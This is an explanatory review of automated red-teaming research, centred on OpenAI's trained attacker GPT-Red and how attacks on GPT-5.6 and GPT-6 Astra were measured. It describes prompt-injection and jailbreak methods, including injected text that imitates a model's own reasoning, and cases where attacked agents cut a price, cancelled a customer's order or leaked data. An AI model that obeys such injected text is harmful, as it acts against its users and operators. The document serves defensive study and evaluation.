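Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker succeeds more often when it can learn from its earlier queries to the defender. Given a fixed number of queries, the attacker either made independent attempts, as in best-of-N, or saw the results of earlier attempts before making each new one. The sequential method succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. The attacker was a prompted model rather than GPT-Red, so the result doesn't show the effect of GPT-Red's training.

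*Jailbreak-Zero* and *MT-JailBench* had found less benefit in revising failed attacks, possibly because their tasks were different. Here the attacker had to make the defender break a precise instruction, and it got detailed feedback on each attempt.

A second experiment compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: one working from instructions, the same attacker able to query the defender, and one that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on tests they hadn't been trained on. This result is the paper's best evidence that training the attacker is worthwhile. The experiment used a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender and tested only direct injections.

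OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition that were not part of the model's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-Red* (2026).

Training accounts for only part of that lead. GPT-5.5, which has no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better once it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries. The human competitors may not have been able to test drafts as freely or see as much of the target's behaviour. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

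Two smaller tests suggest that the skill carries over to other systems. In one, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the live agent, including lowering a price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. In the other, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued to improve.

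### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The reported results depend heavily on which attacks the testers used. The table gives the share that succeeded, with robustness scores converted to failure rates:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.05% |
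| GPT-Red attacking live in the 2025 competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Text that imitates the target's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | 11% to just under 50% |

The first row is a static test, since people wrote those attacks for older models. The third row is an adaptive test, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, GPT-Red. GPT-Red could no longer break the model often, which is a good sign, but a different attacker might do better.

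The fourth row shows how much training can reduce a weakness once the developer knows about it. An early version of GPT-Red found that a model may mistake inserted text for its own chain of thought. On OpenAI's test of these attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The weakness is specific to reasoning models, because older chat models had no chain of thought for attackers to imitate.

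The last row is the hardest test. OpenAI sorted some of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept whole datasets and the entire domain of agentic coding out of training and used them for testing. Robustness on all of these tests rose during training, to between just over 50% and 89%. The high failure rates show that many stronger attacks still worked after training on known ones. They don't describe ordinary use, because the tests favour unusually difficult attacks and settings.

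The trained attacker in *Climbing the Hill*, a study from outside OpenAI, succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra in nearly a fifth of single attempts. This also suggests that OpenAI's figure of under 4% for GPT-5.6 Sol is specific to one attacker and one set of scenarios. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and model versions differed.

### Automated attackers in recent system cards

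By late 2026, OpenAI regularly covered automated attackers in its system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's earlier use of a trained attacker to protect its browser agent. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that an automatic search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about 80 years on a single one. It also planned to continue automated red-teaming after release.

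OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses GPT-Red and similar attackers to test for jailbreaks as well as prompt injections. One test replays a fixed set of prompts that these attackers wrote to break earlier models. Half of them come from an attacker that was not used to produce the training data. In another test, separate attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes an item only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. These are sensible responses to two common faults in this literature, testing with the same attacker used in training and not reporting the number of attempts. The tests cover only the model, without the classifiers that also protect the deployed product.

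OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of a set of jailbreaks aimed at getting cybersecurity help, while Astra refused 91.5%. Sol had failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The two tests aren't equally hard, but Sol's robustness to injection clearly hadn't made it equally robust to jailbreaks.

On injection, the card includes results from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems:

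| Test | Before Astra | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections in OpenAI's GPT-Red evaluation, failures per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Failures fell about 18-fold on OpenAI's own measure, but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's measure counts any success in 15 tries, but this explains little of the difference. If the tries were independent, its figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per try, which is still only a 3.5-fold drop. Astra's Gray Swan result also comes from a version with safeguards enabled, which may have contributed to it.

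Anthropic also cites outside injection tests. It reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, and later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark for indirect injection. These results compare models with one another and don't show how much a trained attacker contributed to their robustness.

### Is it a self-improving cycle?

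OpenAI describes GPT-Red as the start of a "flywheel" for safety. A stronger attacker produces better training data, which makes the next model more robust, and the next attacker then gets better practice against that model.

The comparison of defenders trained against different attackers is reasonable evidence that better attackers produce better defenders. The evidence that better defenders in turn produce better attackers comes from a single experiment, in which Wallace and colleagues found that attackers from later in a self-play run were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender. Across product generations, they report that attack success rates fell with each release. OpenAI had been training models on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners since GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The falling rates show that the defenders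 improved against a given attacker, but not that the improved defenders then produced a better attacker.

OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defenders, designed most of the tests and reported the results. The results may still be right, and Gray Swan's figures support their general direction. But training an attacker and defenders together can produce steady improvement on its own tests while missing weaknesses that the training environments leave out. People still choose those environments, the graders and the rules for a valid attack. In a convincing test, outsiders would train a new attacker against the finished model, with a stated budget, and compare its success with that of a similar attacker against the previous model.

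The cycle could also slow down. Jailbreak-R1 learned poorly from a target it could rarely break, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same when their defender got too far ahead, although Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to provide a better learning signal. Attacks on Astra succeed 0.21% of the time, so six independent attempts would all fail about 98.7% of the time. GPT-Red can work around this by making many queries before it submits an attack and by practising on older, weaker defenders. Only results from the next attacker will show whether these methods are enough to keep finding new weaknesses in models like Astra.
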